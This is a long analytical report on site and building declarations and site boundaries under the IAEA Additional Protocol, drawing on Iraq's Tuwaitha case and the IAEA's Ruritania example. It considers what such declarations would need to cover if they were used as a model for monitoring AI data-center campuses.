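# Site and Building Declarations under the IAEA Additional Protocol as a Model for AI Data-Center Campuses

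## Why nuclear inspectors came to ask about every building

A site declaration is a government's building-by-building description, with a map, of each place where it has nuclear facilities. Only states that have accepted the Additional Protocol must send one to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states keep their civilian nuclear material out of weapons. The protocol follows a 1997 model text and expands both what a state must tell the IAEA and where inspectors may go. For the previous 25 years, inspectors had worked without such declarations. Governments agreed to change this because Iraq had carried on part of a secret weapons programme at a research centre outside Baghdad, in buildings next to the ones the IAEA was inspecting. Site declarations could also be a model for monitoring large AI data centers, which are groups of buildings too. An agreement to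 monitor them would have to settle which buildings a state must describe.

### What safeguards cover

The IAEA's statute has committed it since 1957 to spreading the peaceful uses of atomic energy and to ensuring, as far as it can, that its help does not further any military purpose. It pursues the second aim through safeguards, meaning accounting, inspection and monitoring to confirm that nobody turns nuclear material to weapons. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reproduces the text of the 1960s safeguards system. Under that system, safeguards applied to particular items, such as a reactor that a state had acquired through the IAEA, or fuel that two governments had agreed to put under the agency's control. So a country could have one reactor under inspection and another that inspectors never saw.

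The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, replaced this item-by-item coverage for most countries. Each party without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards on all the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. Between June 1970 and March 1971, a committee open to every IAEA member worked out a standard text for the safeguards agreements, and the Board of Governors, the IAEA's policy-making body, approved it in April 1971. Diplomats still call the text by its document number, INFCIRC/153, and an agreement that follows it is a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The stated objective of these agreements is "the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". The state reports its nuclear material and records every movement of it, and inspectors measure the material and compare the results with the state's records.

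### Inspection at agreed points

A comprehensive agreement covers all the nuclear material in a country, but inspectors looked only where the state said the material was. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history funded by the US Department of Energy, attribute this partly to the 1970 negotiators' view that the main obstacle to a bomb was getting plutonium or enriched uranium. The negotiators therefore devised ways of tracking that material. They also disagreed about how intrusive inspections should be, and the text was a compromise. On routine visits, inspectors had access only to "strategic points", the spots inside a declared facility that the IAEA and the state had agreed were necessary and sufficient for checking the material accounts.

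Specialists call a declaration correct if everything in it is accounted for, and complete if the state has left nothing out. The opening paragraphs of INFCIRC/153 give the IAEA the right and the duty to check both, but the document's detailed procedures mainly served to check correctness. The IAEA's Director General could go beyond those procedures and request a special inspection at another location if he had inadequate information. But governments came to see such requests as confrontational, and before 1993 the IAEA had carried out only one special inspection, in Romania, at the request of a government that wanted to clear up what its predecessor had done.

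The rules on new construction also let a state wait until 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived to give the IAEA a facility's design information, the basic description that inspectors use to plan their work. A state could therefore nearly finish a plant in secret without breaking its agreement. Rosenthal and colleagues suspect that these gaps were tolerated on the unstated assumption that another country's intelligence service would notice any cheating and tell the IAEA where to look.

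### Tuwaitha

Iraq had been a party to the NPT since 1969, and the IAEA inspected its nuclear research centre at Al Tuwaitha twice a year. Thorne (1992), a former member of the IAEA team that later investigated Iraq, wrote in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that inspectors visited two research reactors, a small fuel-making laboratory and a store, which together covered "not much more than a quarter of the site". Iraq's agreement did not oblige it to explain what the rest was for, and inspectors had no routine right to visit it. In remarks included in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Activities*, Dimitri Perricos, who led the first inspection after the Gulf War, recalled his surprise at the site's size. He said safeguards inspectors had known three or four buildings and had never entered a newer area where Iraq did most of its clandestine development work.

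He could see it in 1991 only because the rules had changed, and only for Iraq. On 3 April, after Iraq's defeat, the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which gave the IAEA the right to inspect anything nuclear in the country and the job of removing anything that could be used in a weapon. The IAEA set up a six-person Action Team, and in mid-May 34 inspectors reached Tuwaitha, where bombs had hit every important building.

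The inspectors listed the buildings at Al-Tuwaitha in an annex to the IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991), which the Security Council circulated that July. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a research group in Washington, has an English version, *List of Buildings at Al-Tuwaitha*. The list has 90 numbered entries, including caravans, cooling towers and electrical substations. Each entry gives the use that Iraqi officials stated on 15 May 1991, and about two dozen also have a remark where the inspector disagreed. Some of the corrections are trivial, such as number 76, which Iraq called a substation and the inspector called a canteen. Others are less trivial. One of the "mechanical workshops and stores" was a graphite workshop, and a neutron generator stood in what Iraq had described as a workshop for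 engineering services.

The most important building on the list, number 80, appears as "nuclear physics laboratories" with no remark. Iraq said that its staff had studied plasmas and ion sources there, made magnets, and planned to run a cyclotron. The inspectors doubted this because the building's 7.4-megawatt electrical supply and its cooling equipment were out of proportion to the declared work. Both fit electromagnetic isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium that uses a great deal of electricity. In this method, a magnetic field bends a beam of uranium ions so that the lighter and heavier isotopes land in different collectors. Building 85, which Iraq said was for chemical research, had an unusually extensive ventilation system and could have housed the chemistry that goes with the method. After the first team left, Iraqi crews demolished these two buildings more thoroughly than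 any others and levelled the ground. The second team found it hard to think of an innocent explanation for this.

At that point the case rested on inference. In its report of 11 July 1991, the IAEA conjectured that Iraq had run about five separators in the two buildings, and estimated that in two years at most they could have made no more than 3 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Iraq had by then begun to admit the main points. On 7 July it declared enrichment work by three methods, including the electromagnetic one, and the separation of plutonium. Rosenthal and colleagues, who could draw on the IAEA's later reports to the Security Council, write that Iraq had secretly irradiated uranium at undeclared locations around Tuwaitha and extracted plutonium from it (about six grams, according to Thorne). They also list converting uranium into the compounds needed for enrichment, building and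 running separators, and working on a neutron initiator, the component that starts the chain reaction in a bomb.

The ordinary safeguards had meanwhile worked as their designers intended. The first team found all the highly enriched fuel that Iraq had declared before the war, some in the damaged reactor building and some where Iraqi staff had buried it during the bombing. Inspectors who came twice a year to check only that fuel would have correctly concluded that none was missing.

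A list of buildings probably would not have stopped Iraq by itself. The production plants were elsewhere, and a description of Tuwaitha would not have revealed them. At one of them, Tarmiya, Iraq claimed to make transformers in a building with a power supply of more than 100 megawatts. A list for Tuwaitha might also have missed two large halls with heavy power and cooling connections, which the second inspection team found just outside the site's earth bank. Iraq called the place a truck repair shop and then a machine shop, but the team thought that Iraq had tested magnets there. A government hiding a weapons programme will not fill in forms honestly either, and Iraq gave misleading answers in May 1991 even with inspectors on the site. A list still gives some help because it commits the state to a use for each building, which an inspector with a right of entry can compare with the wiring,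 the ventilation and the traces of uranium on the walls. Without a list, the inspector has no declared use to check. On 8 October 1991, Hans Blix, then Director General, told the Security Council that mapping Iraq's nuclear activities had proved a much larger and more arduous task than expected (IAEA, 1991). Six teams had by then spent over 2,000 person-days on it.

### From the first proposals to the 1997 text

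Blix's staff sent the Board its first proposals in November 1991, relying on powers that the IAEA already had. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the right to special inspections, adding that it expected them only "on rare occasions". That year it also changed the rules so that states would hand over design information earlier. Events in North Korea and South Africa kept the subject urgent. In North Korea, American satellite pictures showed two undeclared structures close to the plant that separated plutonium. The government called them military and refused access, and in 1993 the Board reported the country to the Security Council. South Africa, which had just joined the NPT, was far more open. Inspectors there took an interest in an abandoned laboratory for testing chain reactions, just outside the security fence of the Pelindaba nuclear site. In both countries, some of the structures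 that raised questions were right beside a declared facility.

In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2, a study that examined the technical, legal and financial aspects of stronger safeguards and tested some measures in the field. The staff then drafted a protocol and gave it to the Board in June 1996. Committee 24, which was open to all member states, negotiated over the draft from July 1996 to April 1997, and the Board approved the result on 15 May 1997 as the Model Additional Protocol. The abstract of *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010), a paper from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, attributes this speed, which is unusual for such an agreement, to the fairly complete draft with which the committee started. Rosenthal and colleagues also describe how states with large nuclear industries worried about cost and intrusion, and how it helped that the nuclear-weapon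 states, which the treaty exempts from comprehensive safeguards, offered to accept at least some of the measures themselves. The final protocol kept access to whole sites but dropped several other ideas, including reports on dual-use equipment, which the United States had wanted.

### What a site declaration is for

The protocol's principal aim, according to the 2002 IAEA booklet *IAEA Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols*, is to provide assurance about undeclared activities as well as declared ones. For a nuclear site, this means assurance that nobody is using a declared facility's staff, equipment and services for undeclared work nearby. Secret nuclear work is hard to do on an empty site because it needs people who can handle radioactive material, shielded rooms, somewhere to treat the waste, and a plausible reason for having them. A research centre already has all of these. Tuwaitha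 had a waste treatment station, an isotope laboratory with shielded cells and a large scientific staff, which Iraq could use for both declared and secret work. To support its secret research there, Iraq even used small quantities of uranium that the IAEA had legitimately exempted from safeguards.

This is why the obligation covers buildings that contain no nuclear material. A canteen or a machine shop doesn't matter for plutonium accounting, but a state could hide a laboratory by labelling it as one. Article 2.a.(iii) of the model text requires the state to describe each building on the site, and the access provisions allow inspectors to go anywhere on it. The protocol thus deals with the part of the Iraqi programme that shared a site with declared facilities. For plants like Tarmiya, it relies on tools outside the site declaration, such as reports on manufacturing and exports.

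Like Tuwaitha, an AI data-center campus has many buildings that share services. An inspector shown one data hall, a room full of racked computers, learns little about the hall next door, although both may use the same substation and cooling plant. The power supply to building 80 at Tuwaitha was suspicious because a physics laboratory should not need 7.4 megawatts. Data halls normally use a lot of power, so an inspector would learn nothing from a heavy load without a declared figure to compare it with. As of October 2026, no international agreement publicly known to be in force requires states to declare their AI sites, so it is still undecided what a declaration should contain and how far from the first data hall it should extend.

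## What a nuclear site declaration contains

The Additional Protocol covers site declarations in two sentences. Article 2.a.(iii) obliges a state to give the IAEA "a general description of each building on each site, including its use". The state must also describe the contents "if not apparent from that description" and include a map. This text does not specify how much to write about a laboratory or whether a tent counts as a building. During the negotiations, Committee 24 therefore asked the IAEA's staff for guidelines and a standard form. The staff issued a first version in August 1997 and, after states commented, a revised version, the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004).

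Unlike the protocol, the guidelines are not binding, but with minor exceptions every state that submitted declarations before 2004 followed them. Much of the useful detail, including the size of each building and the exact boundary on the map, comes from the guidelines rather than the article. If a state left out its floor areas, the IAEA would have trouble showing that it had broken a rule. The IAEA could still ask for the figures under Article 2.c, which obliges a state to amplify or clarify its declarations where relevant to safeguards.

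### The form, field by field

A state fills in one form for each site, with a separate line for each building. The IAEA's example uses an invented country, Ruritania, which has a nuclear research centre named AEC-NRC and a power station named RBA. The table below lists the main fields and Ruritania's entries for one building at the research centre, RA-18.

| Field | What the state enters | Ruritania's entry |
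|---|---|---|
| Site identification | A name or code that fits only this site | AEC-NRC |
| Declaration number and date | The next number in the state's own sequence | 3, dated 14 October 2001 |
| Declaration period | The date, or the span of dates, that the information describes | As of 1 October 2001 |
| Entry | The line number within the declaration | 21 |
| Ref. | Related lines in this or other declarations | 2-1 and 5-1 |
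| Facility/LOF code | The safeguards code, if the building belongs to a facility or a location outside facilities | Blank |
| Building | The number or name that marks the building on the map | RA-18 |
| General description | Size, use and, where needed, contents | One floor, 1,070 square metres; enrichment development centre, including centrifuge manufacturing; about a third leased to the Advanced Projects Agency; managed access possible in some areas |
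| Comments | Optional explanations | Blank |

The cross-reference field can be understood only alongside the state's other declarations under the protocol, which cover subjects such as research, uranium mines, exports and ten-year plans. Ruritania numbers all its declarations in one sequence and numbers the lines within each, so 5-1 means line 1 of declaration 5, Ruritania's list of nuclear-related manufacturing.

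The facility code links a building to ordinary safeguards. A facility is a reactor, a processing, enrichment or separate storage plant, or any other place that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material. An effective kilogram is one kilogram of plutonium or, usually, a larger weight of uranium that depends on its enrichment. A place that customarily uses one effective kilogram or less is a location outside facilities, or LOF. Both have codes from the IAEA's accounting system, and the state leaves the field blank for a building that belongs to neither.

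The general description takes the most work. The IAEA asks for the number of floors and the approximate total floor area, or else the building's dimensions. It also asks for the building's use and, if they are not obvious, its main contents. For the research centre's cafeteria, Ruritania lists only a serving area and a store. For a building where staff examine used fuel, it lists hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material by remote control. A state need not repeat design information it has already supplied for a facility, as long as that information is up to date.

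A state does not have to declare a building's past uses, but the IAEA recommends doing so, especially if the building once held nuclear material. The reason, according to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), is that inspectors may take environmental samples at every building on a site, and the IAEA will want an explanation if the samples contain traces of old work. In a separate guide on providing information, the IAEA (2016) describes a state that had some activities left over from a former weapons programme. The state hired a university to research the programme's history and attached the report to its first declaration.

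"Building" has a broader meaning here than in everyday speech. The 2004 guidelines include "other relevant structures", including temporary ones, without a time limit. A 2016 IAEA guide added a rule of thumb that a state should report a tent or temporary building that will stand for a substantial period, such as a year, but can leave out one that is put up and taken down within a year. The guide also extends the description to underground structures, land used for storing equipment, and any place inside the boundary that is visible in a satellite image.

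The map must show the exact boundary, every building and other structure, and features such as roads, railways and rivers, along with the scale and the direction of north. The IAEA asks for the coordinates of at least one point, if possible, so that its staff can find the buildings on satellite images. By 2016 it preferred digital files that its mapping system could read, and recommended a second map where some buildings are far from the main facility.

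### Ruritania's research centre

The declaration for AEC-NRC has 26 entries. The first three are the centre's nuclear facilities: a small pilot centrifuge cascade for enriching uranium, a plant that makes and tests fuel, and a reactor for research and for producing radioisotopes. Ruritania gives no floor areas for these and refers instead to design information it sent in 1998, 1991 and 1982. The next 19 entries are buildings RA-1 to RA-19, with a total declared floor area of about 18,300 square metres. The last four are security gates.

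Only five of the 26 entries have a facility or LOF code. The other 21 resemble the parts of Tuwaitha that inspectors had no routine right to visit before 1991. Many are mundane, such as offices, stores, a visitor centre and the heating plant. Others have equipment or staff that a secret programme could use. The largest, RA-16, has 3,000 square metres of floor space and an extensive set of hot cells for producing radioisotopes. In RA-15, staff study how to treat highly radioactive waste and turn it into glass, and RA-19 has mechanical and optical workshops.

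A complete list, including even the cafeteria and four gates, is easy to check against a satellite image, because each roof inside the boundary should have a matching line. If states could leave out whatever they considered harmless, an analyst who found an unlisted roof could not tell whether it was a concealed laboratory or an omitted cafeteria. Ruritania left three buildings, B-1 to B-3, outside the boundary and explained why in an attachment.

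The cross-references matter most for building RA-18. Its line in the site declaration mentions centrifuge manufacturing without naming the manufacturer. The manufacturer is listed under reference 5-1 as Rotating Machines Inc., which makes rotor tubes and assembles centrifuges for the pilot cascade on the same site. It could produce about 200 a year and made 20 in the period. Reference 2-1 covers the Advanced Projects Agency, a government laboratory that is using its share of the building for a privately funded study of whether a laser method for separating stable isotopes would also work on uranium. The laboratory expects to finish the study by the end of 2003. Both entries refer back to the line for RA-18. Ritania's ten-year plan also refers to the laser study and schedules laboratory tests for 2003 to 2006, depending on the results. From one line on a list of buildings, an analyst can therefore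 find out who works in RA-18, which plant the centrifuges are for, and what may happen there later.

The analyst can also notice when declarations do not quite match. On 2 May 2002 Ruritania filed its first update for the site, as declaration 14. Its only line is a new entry for RA-18, which shows the Advanced Projects Agency leasing half of the building instead of a third. The entry also omits the earlier remark about managed access, meaning visits arranged to protect secrets and safety. The IAEA assumes that the 25 entries missing from the update still hold. Ruritania does not explain what the extra space is for. In its research update of the same date, it reports that a companion study at the agency's headquarters will run longer, but does not mention the laser study in RA-18. With a real state, this would be a natural point to clarify.

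### Ruritania's power station

The declaration for the power station is half as long. Three of its 13 entries are parts of the facility itself, a 900-megawatt reactor: the reactor and spent-fuel building, a service building with a bunker for irradiated equipment, and the turbine building. The other ten include a gatehouse, a store, a 70-square-metre cafeteria and a building where staff package low-level waste. Five of the ten supply or move water or electricity: a power house, a water treatment building, a pump house with electric pumps and diesel backup, a substation and a switchyard. The 2,000-square-metre switchyard has its own entry, although few people would call it a building.

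The line for the reactor refers to Ruritania's ten-year plan, which includes a second reactor of the same size on the site, with construction starting by the end of 2002. The power house has room for the turbines the second reactor will need. Without the plan, an analyst might wonder why the power house was bigger than one reactor required.

This list has many entries for power and cooling, so it is closer than the research centre's to what a data-center campus would need. But Ruritania gives the substation's floor area, 700 square metres, without its capacity in megawatts, which matters for AI but which the IAEA does not ask for. Using the same format, Iraq could have described building 80 at Tuwaitha without mentioning the electrical supply that made inspectors suspicious.

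### When the declaration is due

A state has 180 days after its protocol enters into force to send its first site declarations. Ruritania's protocol entered into force on 30 April 2001, so its declarations were due on 27 October, and it dated them 14 October. A state may describe its sites as of any date within the 180 days, and Ruritania chose 1 October.

After that, the state sends an update by 15 May each year for the previous calendar year. Ruritania's first update covered only the last three months of 2001. A state should restate in full any entry that has changed. If nothing has changed, it still has to say so, as Ruritania did for the power station with the words "No change". States may send corrections and additions at any time. If a protocol enters into force in the second half of a year, the IAEA suggests that the initial declaration describe conditions on 31 December. It then expects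 the first update in May of the year after next.

On this schedule, a building that opens on 1 January need not appear in a declaration until 15 May of the following year, more than 16 months later. States must report some other information to the IAEA much sooner. According to the IAEA, a state must report a significant change to a facility's design as soon as it decides to make it, and a change at a LOF within 30 days after it happens. States report exports of listed nuclear equipment every quarter. The drafters could accept a yearly cycle for the buildings around a facility because the nuclear material and the plant that handles it are reported on the faster schedules.

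### Who compiles it

The state is responsible for the declaration, but the details of what is in the buildings come from the organisations on the site, and there may be many of them. The IAEA recommends having a site representative collect the details from every organisation and pass them to the national safeguards authority, which checks them before sending them to the IAEA. One authority appoints a coordinator every February and sends staff to each facility to confirm the changes. Another had to type in some facilities' data by hand because it could not merge the data electronically. The next year it required everyone to report by 31 January, to leave time for checking.

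Tenants are particularly hard to declare because a research centre may lease spare buildings to companies that have nothing to do with nuclear work and change from year to year. The IAEA allows a state to enter a generic description, such as "leased office space", and to list the owner or property manager as the permanent contact. The national authority must then make sure that this person will let inspectors in. This saves paperwork, but the IAEA learns very little about the building.

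The form seems to have changed little, since in 2016 the IAEA still referred states to the 2004 guidelines for how to describe a building. In 2004 states could prepare declarations with Protocol Reporter, a free IAEA program on CD-ROM, and send them on a diskette in the diplomatic pouch or as an encrypted e-mail attachment. The 2016 guide describes version 3 of the program, which lets a state attach map files and update an earlier declaration more easily. Encryption remained standard because a list of what is in each building of a nuclear site would also be useful to a thief or a saboteur.

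In the European Union, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) runs its own safeguards system alongside the IAEA's. Its Additional Protocol for the member states without nuclear weapons entered into force on 30 April 2004. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (Euratom) 2025/492* (2025) reproduces the text of a new safeguards regulation, which the member states approved on 18 February 2025 to replace the one from 2005. The new text makes the site representative a legal role, held by a person, company or other body that the member state designates as responsible for the site's declaration. The Community and the member state delimit the site together, whereas in the model protocol the state does so. Holders of small amounts of nuclear material whom the authorities have grouped as one national LOF may together count as one site. The definition of a site does not cover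 France, which has nuclear weapons and its own protocol. The preamble also calls for operators to submit reports and declarations electronically.

### What the form leaves out

The form has no measure of how much work goes on in a building. For RA-16, Ruritania states that staff produce radioisotopes, but not how many or how often they use the hot cells. A separate article, 2.a.(iv), requires a description of the scale of operations, but only for 15 listed activities, such as assembling centrifuges and making nuclear-grade graphite. That is why the output of the centrifuge workshop in RA-18 appears in declaration 5 and not in the site declaration. For nuclear facilities, design information and material accounts supply the missing detail, but a workshop or waste laboratory next door has only its entry in the site declaration. Inspectors with a copy of this form for a data-center campus would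 know that a building was a data hall, but not how many chips it held or how heavily the operator used them.

The description also covers whole buildings rather than individual rooms. Ruritania reports that the Advanced Projects Agency leases a third and later half of RA-18 without saying which rooms, although the neighbouring tenant makes centrifuges. The IAEA does not ask for a floor plan or note in an ordinary entry, though a state may add either, and Ruritania did attach a schematic map for the centrifuge cascade. The form has no field for a building's occupant. An analyst can learn that Rotating Machines Inc. is in RA-18 only by following the reference to another declaration, and this works because centrifuge manufacturing is on the protocol's list. A company in the same building whose work was not on the list could go unnamed.

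A declaration can miss short-lived work. An update describes the site at the end of the calendar year, so if a state used part of RA-19 as a laboratory from February to October and then cleared it out, the next declaration would look the same as the last. A temporary building that stood for the same months would not need an entry either. More frequent updates would narrow this gap, but they would burden operators and the IAEA, which already describes the large volume of data it receives every 15 May as an operational difficulty.

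Some of these omissions are deliberate. The IAEA says it sought a reasonable balance between the value of more information and the cost of supplying and using it. This balance is easier to defend for a canteen than for a building like RA-18. Using the same short form for both makes declarations simple to fill in and check, but it also lets a state that wants to say as little as possible describe an enrichment workshop almost as briefly as a canteen. A campus agreement could avoid this by asking for more detail on some types of building. A gatehouse might need one line, while a data hall or substation would also need a declared capacity.

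## How the boundary of a nuclear site is drawn

A state must describe every building on a site, but not a building just outside it. A government that wanted to hide a laboratory could therefore lie about its use or draw the boundary to exclude it. Article 18.b of the protocol, which defines "site", lets the state draw the boundary around each facility and each location outside facilities (LOF), including some that have closed, but requires it to include certain nearby installations.

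### The area the state delimits

The definition of a site starts from documents that the state has usually already sent to the IAEA. For a facility, this is the design information, which the state supplies by filling in a questionnaire. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol*, the second volume of a history by Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), reprints the outline in which IAEA staff explained the idea to governments in May 1996. The questionnaire calls for a site plan showing the perimeter, buildings, railways, roads and rivers, and the state itself defines the perimeter. The staff expected few difficulties, since the site would normally be the area inside the outer fence, with some allowance for terrain and man-made boundaries. If there was a security barrier, the line should follow it or run close to it.

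Many of these boundaries are older than the protocol. Ruritania sent the questionnaire for its research reactor in 1982, 15 years before the Board approved the model text. Whoever marked the boundary then had little reason to consider it carefully, because routine inspections did not extend to the buildings around the reactor. Under the protocol, the same boundary determines which buildings the state must describe and where inspectors may ask to go.

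A state gives the IAEA less basic information about a location outside facilities (LOF) than about a facility. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the state describes how the user employs the nuclear material and accounts for it, and gives the geographic location and the user's name and address. This does not show where a laboratory's grounds end, so the state may have to decide that for the first time when it prepares its site declaration.

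In U.S. law, *22 USC 8102* gives "site" the meaning it has in Article 18.b.

### Essential services

If the definition stopped there, a state could draw its line tightly around a reactor and leave the workshops outside. To prevent this, the next sentence requires that the site "shall" include "all" co-located installations "for the provision or use of essential services", so the state cannot leave out any that fit this description.

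Article 18.b gives three examples: hot cells for processing irradiated materials that contain no nuclear material; installations that treat, store or dispose of waste; and buildings associated with the nuclear-related manufacturing that the state reports under Article 2.a.(iv), such as Ruritania's centrifuge workshop. None of these has to contain any uranium or plutonium, but a government that wanted to separate plutonium in secret would need hot cells.

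An installation can qualify by supplying a service or by using one. A waste treatment plant supplies a service to the reactor beside it. On a natural reading, a laboratory that sends its samples to the site's hot cells qualifies as a user.

The protocol does not define "essential services" or "co-located". In its 2004 guidelines, the IAEA interprets essential services as those essential to the nuclear activities of the site, and asks states to declare the installations that provide them if they are near the facility or LOF, but it sets no distance. An installation therefore has to both provide an essential service and be nearby. A waste plant 50 kilometres away would not be co-located even if it took everything a reactor discards, and a car dealer across the road would not count because it provides no essential service.

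The guidelines add a longer list of co-located installations, including decontamination facilities, storage for shielded casks, mechanical workshops and general stores. They also include buildings that house fuel-cycle research, which are not among the article's examples, even if the government does not fund the research. The guidelines are not binding, so a state could contest this, but it would have difficulty arguing for the exclusion of a research building that depended on the enrichment plant next to it.

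### Utilities and computing

The IAEA uses location to decide whether a utility belongs to a nuclear site. No reactor can run without electricity and water, so a literal reading of "essential" might otherwise extend the site to the city waterworks. Electrical substations, water treatment plants and cooling towers belong to the site when they are co-located with the facility. The state need not declare a substation or sewage works that provides an ordinary utility from elsewhere. The entries for Ruritania's power station follow this rule, covering the pump house, substation and switchyard on the site but not the grid beyond them.

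The staff had included substations and water treatment from the beginning, listing both in their 1996 outline together with training centres and marshalling yards. The 2004 list omits marshalling yards and adds cooling towers.

An installation just outside the usual boundary is harder to classify. The state should include it in the site if it provides an essential service, and the IAEA gives a training centre and computing services as examples. Neither involves nuclear material or radioactivity, but secret work could draw on a facility's staff and technology as well as its equipment. People at a training centre learn to run the plant, and engineers may depend on the computing service to design or operate it.

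A substation just outside the fence could fall under either rule. If it also supplies the nearby town, it looks like ordinary utility equipment, and the state can argue that it is not co-located. If the operator built it only to feed an enrichment plant, it is adjacent and the plant cannot run without it, so there is little reason to treat it differently from the training center. The guidelines do not settle this case. For nuclear safeguards, whether the site includes the substation often matters little, because inspectors can measure the nuclear material itself. It would matter more in an agreement on AI data centers if inspectors relied on the power supply to judge how much computing a building could support.

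### What the negotiators changed

The IAEA's staff originally wanted a say in where the line ran. Their draft protocol of May 1996 defined "site" with the same two-sentence structure. According to the IAEA, representatives of 61 states and two intergovernmental organisations in Committee 24 read the draft article by article from 2 to 4 July 1996. The IAEA reported at the time that the text still had passages in brackets when the committee went through it again during a two-week session in October. The table compares the draft with the text the Board approved in May 1997.

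| Point | Staff draft, May 1996 | Adopted text, May 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Who settles the area | The state, "as agreed by the Agency" | The state |
| Closed-down facilities | Covered by the article on access, not by the definition of "site" | Included in the definition |
| Closed-down LOFs | All, through the article on access | Only those with hot cells or where certain fuel-cycle work took place |
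| Waste installations | Those for radioactive waste | Those for waste |
| Nuclear-related industry | Buildings associated with making, assembling or, for some items, maintaining 16 listed items | Buildings associated with 15 listed activities, none of them maintenance |

The negotiators' most important change was to delete "as agreed by the Agency". Those words could have let the IAEA withhold its agreement from a boundary that it thought too tight. Under the adopted text, the state's boundary stands unless it leaves out an installation that provides or uses essential services. The draft already required states to include those installations, in almost the same words. A state knows its own land, leases and security arrangements better than the IAEA does, and it would not want a dispute over a fence to delay its declaration. The drawback is that nobody other than the state has to approve the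 boundary before it takes effect. The European Union's safeguards regulation partly restores outside control, since the Community and the member state define the boundary of each site together.

The other changes had smaller effects. Dropping "radioactive" widened the waste category, at least on paper, so it could cover a chemical waste plant beside a fuel factory. Dropping maintenance narrowed the industrial category. Under the draft, a shop that only repaired electromagnetic separators, which Iraq had built in secret, would have belonged to the site because its work was on the list. Under the adopted text, the state would have to include the shop only if it provided or used an essential service, as a repair shop beside an enrichment plant probably would.

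### Hard cases

The IAEA cannot veto a boundary, so in its guidance on difficult sites it mostly asks the state for reasons. It expects a site to be a single coherent piece of land, and the vast majority are. If a research centre has changed shape over the decades, or an installation that provides an essential service stands apart from the rest, the state can declare one site made up of two or more separate areas, and the IAEA recommends that it attach an explanation.

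The IAEA also recommends that the state explain a boundary that looks "idiosyncratic", for example because the state seems to have altered it to exclude a building. The explanation matters most when the new boundary differs from the one in the state's old design questionnaire. An analyst with both maps can see that a once-straight line now goes around a particular building, but cannot tell from the maps whether there is a good reason, such as a sale or a new road.

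Who owns or runs a building should not affect whether it counts as part of a site. If it did, a government could shrink a site by selling buildings or by having a private company run a sensitive workshop. The IAEA expects many sites to contain buildings that different parties own or administer.

Site boundaries are harder to draw at universities and former nuclear research centres, where most of the work may have nothing to do with nuclear energy. A boundary around a whole campus could include the law faculty because the physics department has a small reactor. The IAEA asks the state to declare the buildings relevant to the nuclear activities, using the same tests as for any other site. The state can describe other nearby buildings in an attachment or in another way agreed with the IAEA. This is important for buildings that once held nuclear material or housed nuclear work. They stay outside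 the site, but the information helps the IAEA plan its work there.

A site can also be very small. It should normally include at least one whole building if it contains a facility, or a LOF that uses its material for nuclear purposes. But many LOFs use nuclear material only for non-nuclear purposes. The IAEA's example is a hospital with a radiation therapy unit shielded by depleted uranium. Its site could be a single room or a few rooms.

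Even that is usually more work than such a place justifies, so the IAEA prefers the state to request a safeguards exemption for nuclear material in non-nuclear use. A hospital that holds only exempted material is no longer a LOF and has no site. Some exempted material must still be reported. According to the IAEA, a manufacturer with 21,500 kilograms of exempted depleted uranium that will be made into shielding must still appear in the state's declarations, because the uranium is not yet in its final form and exceeds 20 tonnes.

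### Buildings B-1 to B-3

Ruritania's research centre is a worked example of a site boundary that moved. In its earlier answers to design questionnaires, Ruritania drew the boundary to include three buildings, B-1, B-2 and B-3. Its 2001 declaration leaves them out and shows the old boundary on the map as a dotted line.

The attachment explains why. Researchers in these buildings once studied how to mine, mill and refine ore with less than 50 parts per million of uranium. They stopped when they found that recovering the uranium would cost more than the world price. Ruritania then sold the buildings. One company now does solid-state physics research in B-1, and another uses B-2 and B-3 for bio-engineering. Both describe their work as highly proprietary, but they are willing to meet the IAEA and deal with any concerns.

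The sale alone would not justify the new boundary, because ownership does not determine what belongs to a site. Ruritania's better argument is that the buildings no longer have a part in the centre's nuclear work. Building RA-18, by contrast, would belong to the site whoever owned it, because the manufacturer there makes centrifuges for the site's own cascade.

An analyst could reasonably ask whether either company still uses the centre's services, which the attachment does not cover. Buying heat from the centre's heating plant would hardly matter, but sending irradiated samples to the hot cells in RA-16 might, because the site also includes co-located installations for the use of essential services. The physics company would be the more obvious one to ask, since solid-state physicists sometimes irradiate materials to study the damage.

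The explanation also helps the IAEA interpret what inspectors find. Samples from the centre might contain traces of uranium ore that none of the 26 declared entries would explain. The IAEA may never have routinely inspected the old studies, because it does not apply ordinary safeguards to material in mining or ore processing.

An attachment gives the IAEA less than an entry in the declaration would, and the guidelines label this one "not part of declaration". The duty to send yearly updates does not cover B-1, B-2 and B-3, so Ruritania would not have to revise the attachment if the physics company moved out and a new tenant began to develop lasers. The IAEA might find out from another declaration, if the lasers were for enriching uranium, or by asking about activities near the site under Article 2.b.(ii). Inspectors may ask to go anywhere inside the boundary, but for these three buildings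 the attachment offers only the owners' willingness to meet. Under the 1996 draft, the IAEA could have made a visit to the buildings a condition of agreeing to the new boundary.

### Closing a site

A reactor still has a site after it shuts down, and the state must go on describing each building there until the reactor is decommissioned. Under Article 18.d, a facility or LOF is closed-down when operations have stopped and the nuclear material has been removed, but it has not been decommissioned. An operator could restart an intact plant, and the hot cells, workshops and waste installations that served it may still work.

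A site ends when the state decommissions the facility. Under the IAEA staff's 1996 outline, which Rosenthal and colleagues reprint, the remaining structures and equipment essential for operation must have been removed or made inoperable. Nuclear material must no longer be stored there, and it must no longer be possible to handle, process or use any. The land does not have to return to a pristine condition, so an empty reactor hall can remain standing after the site ends.

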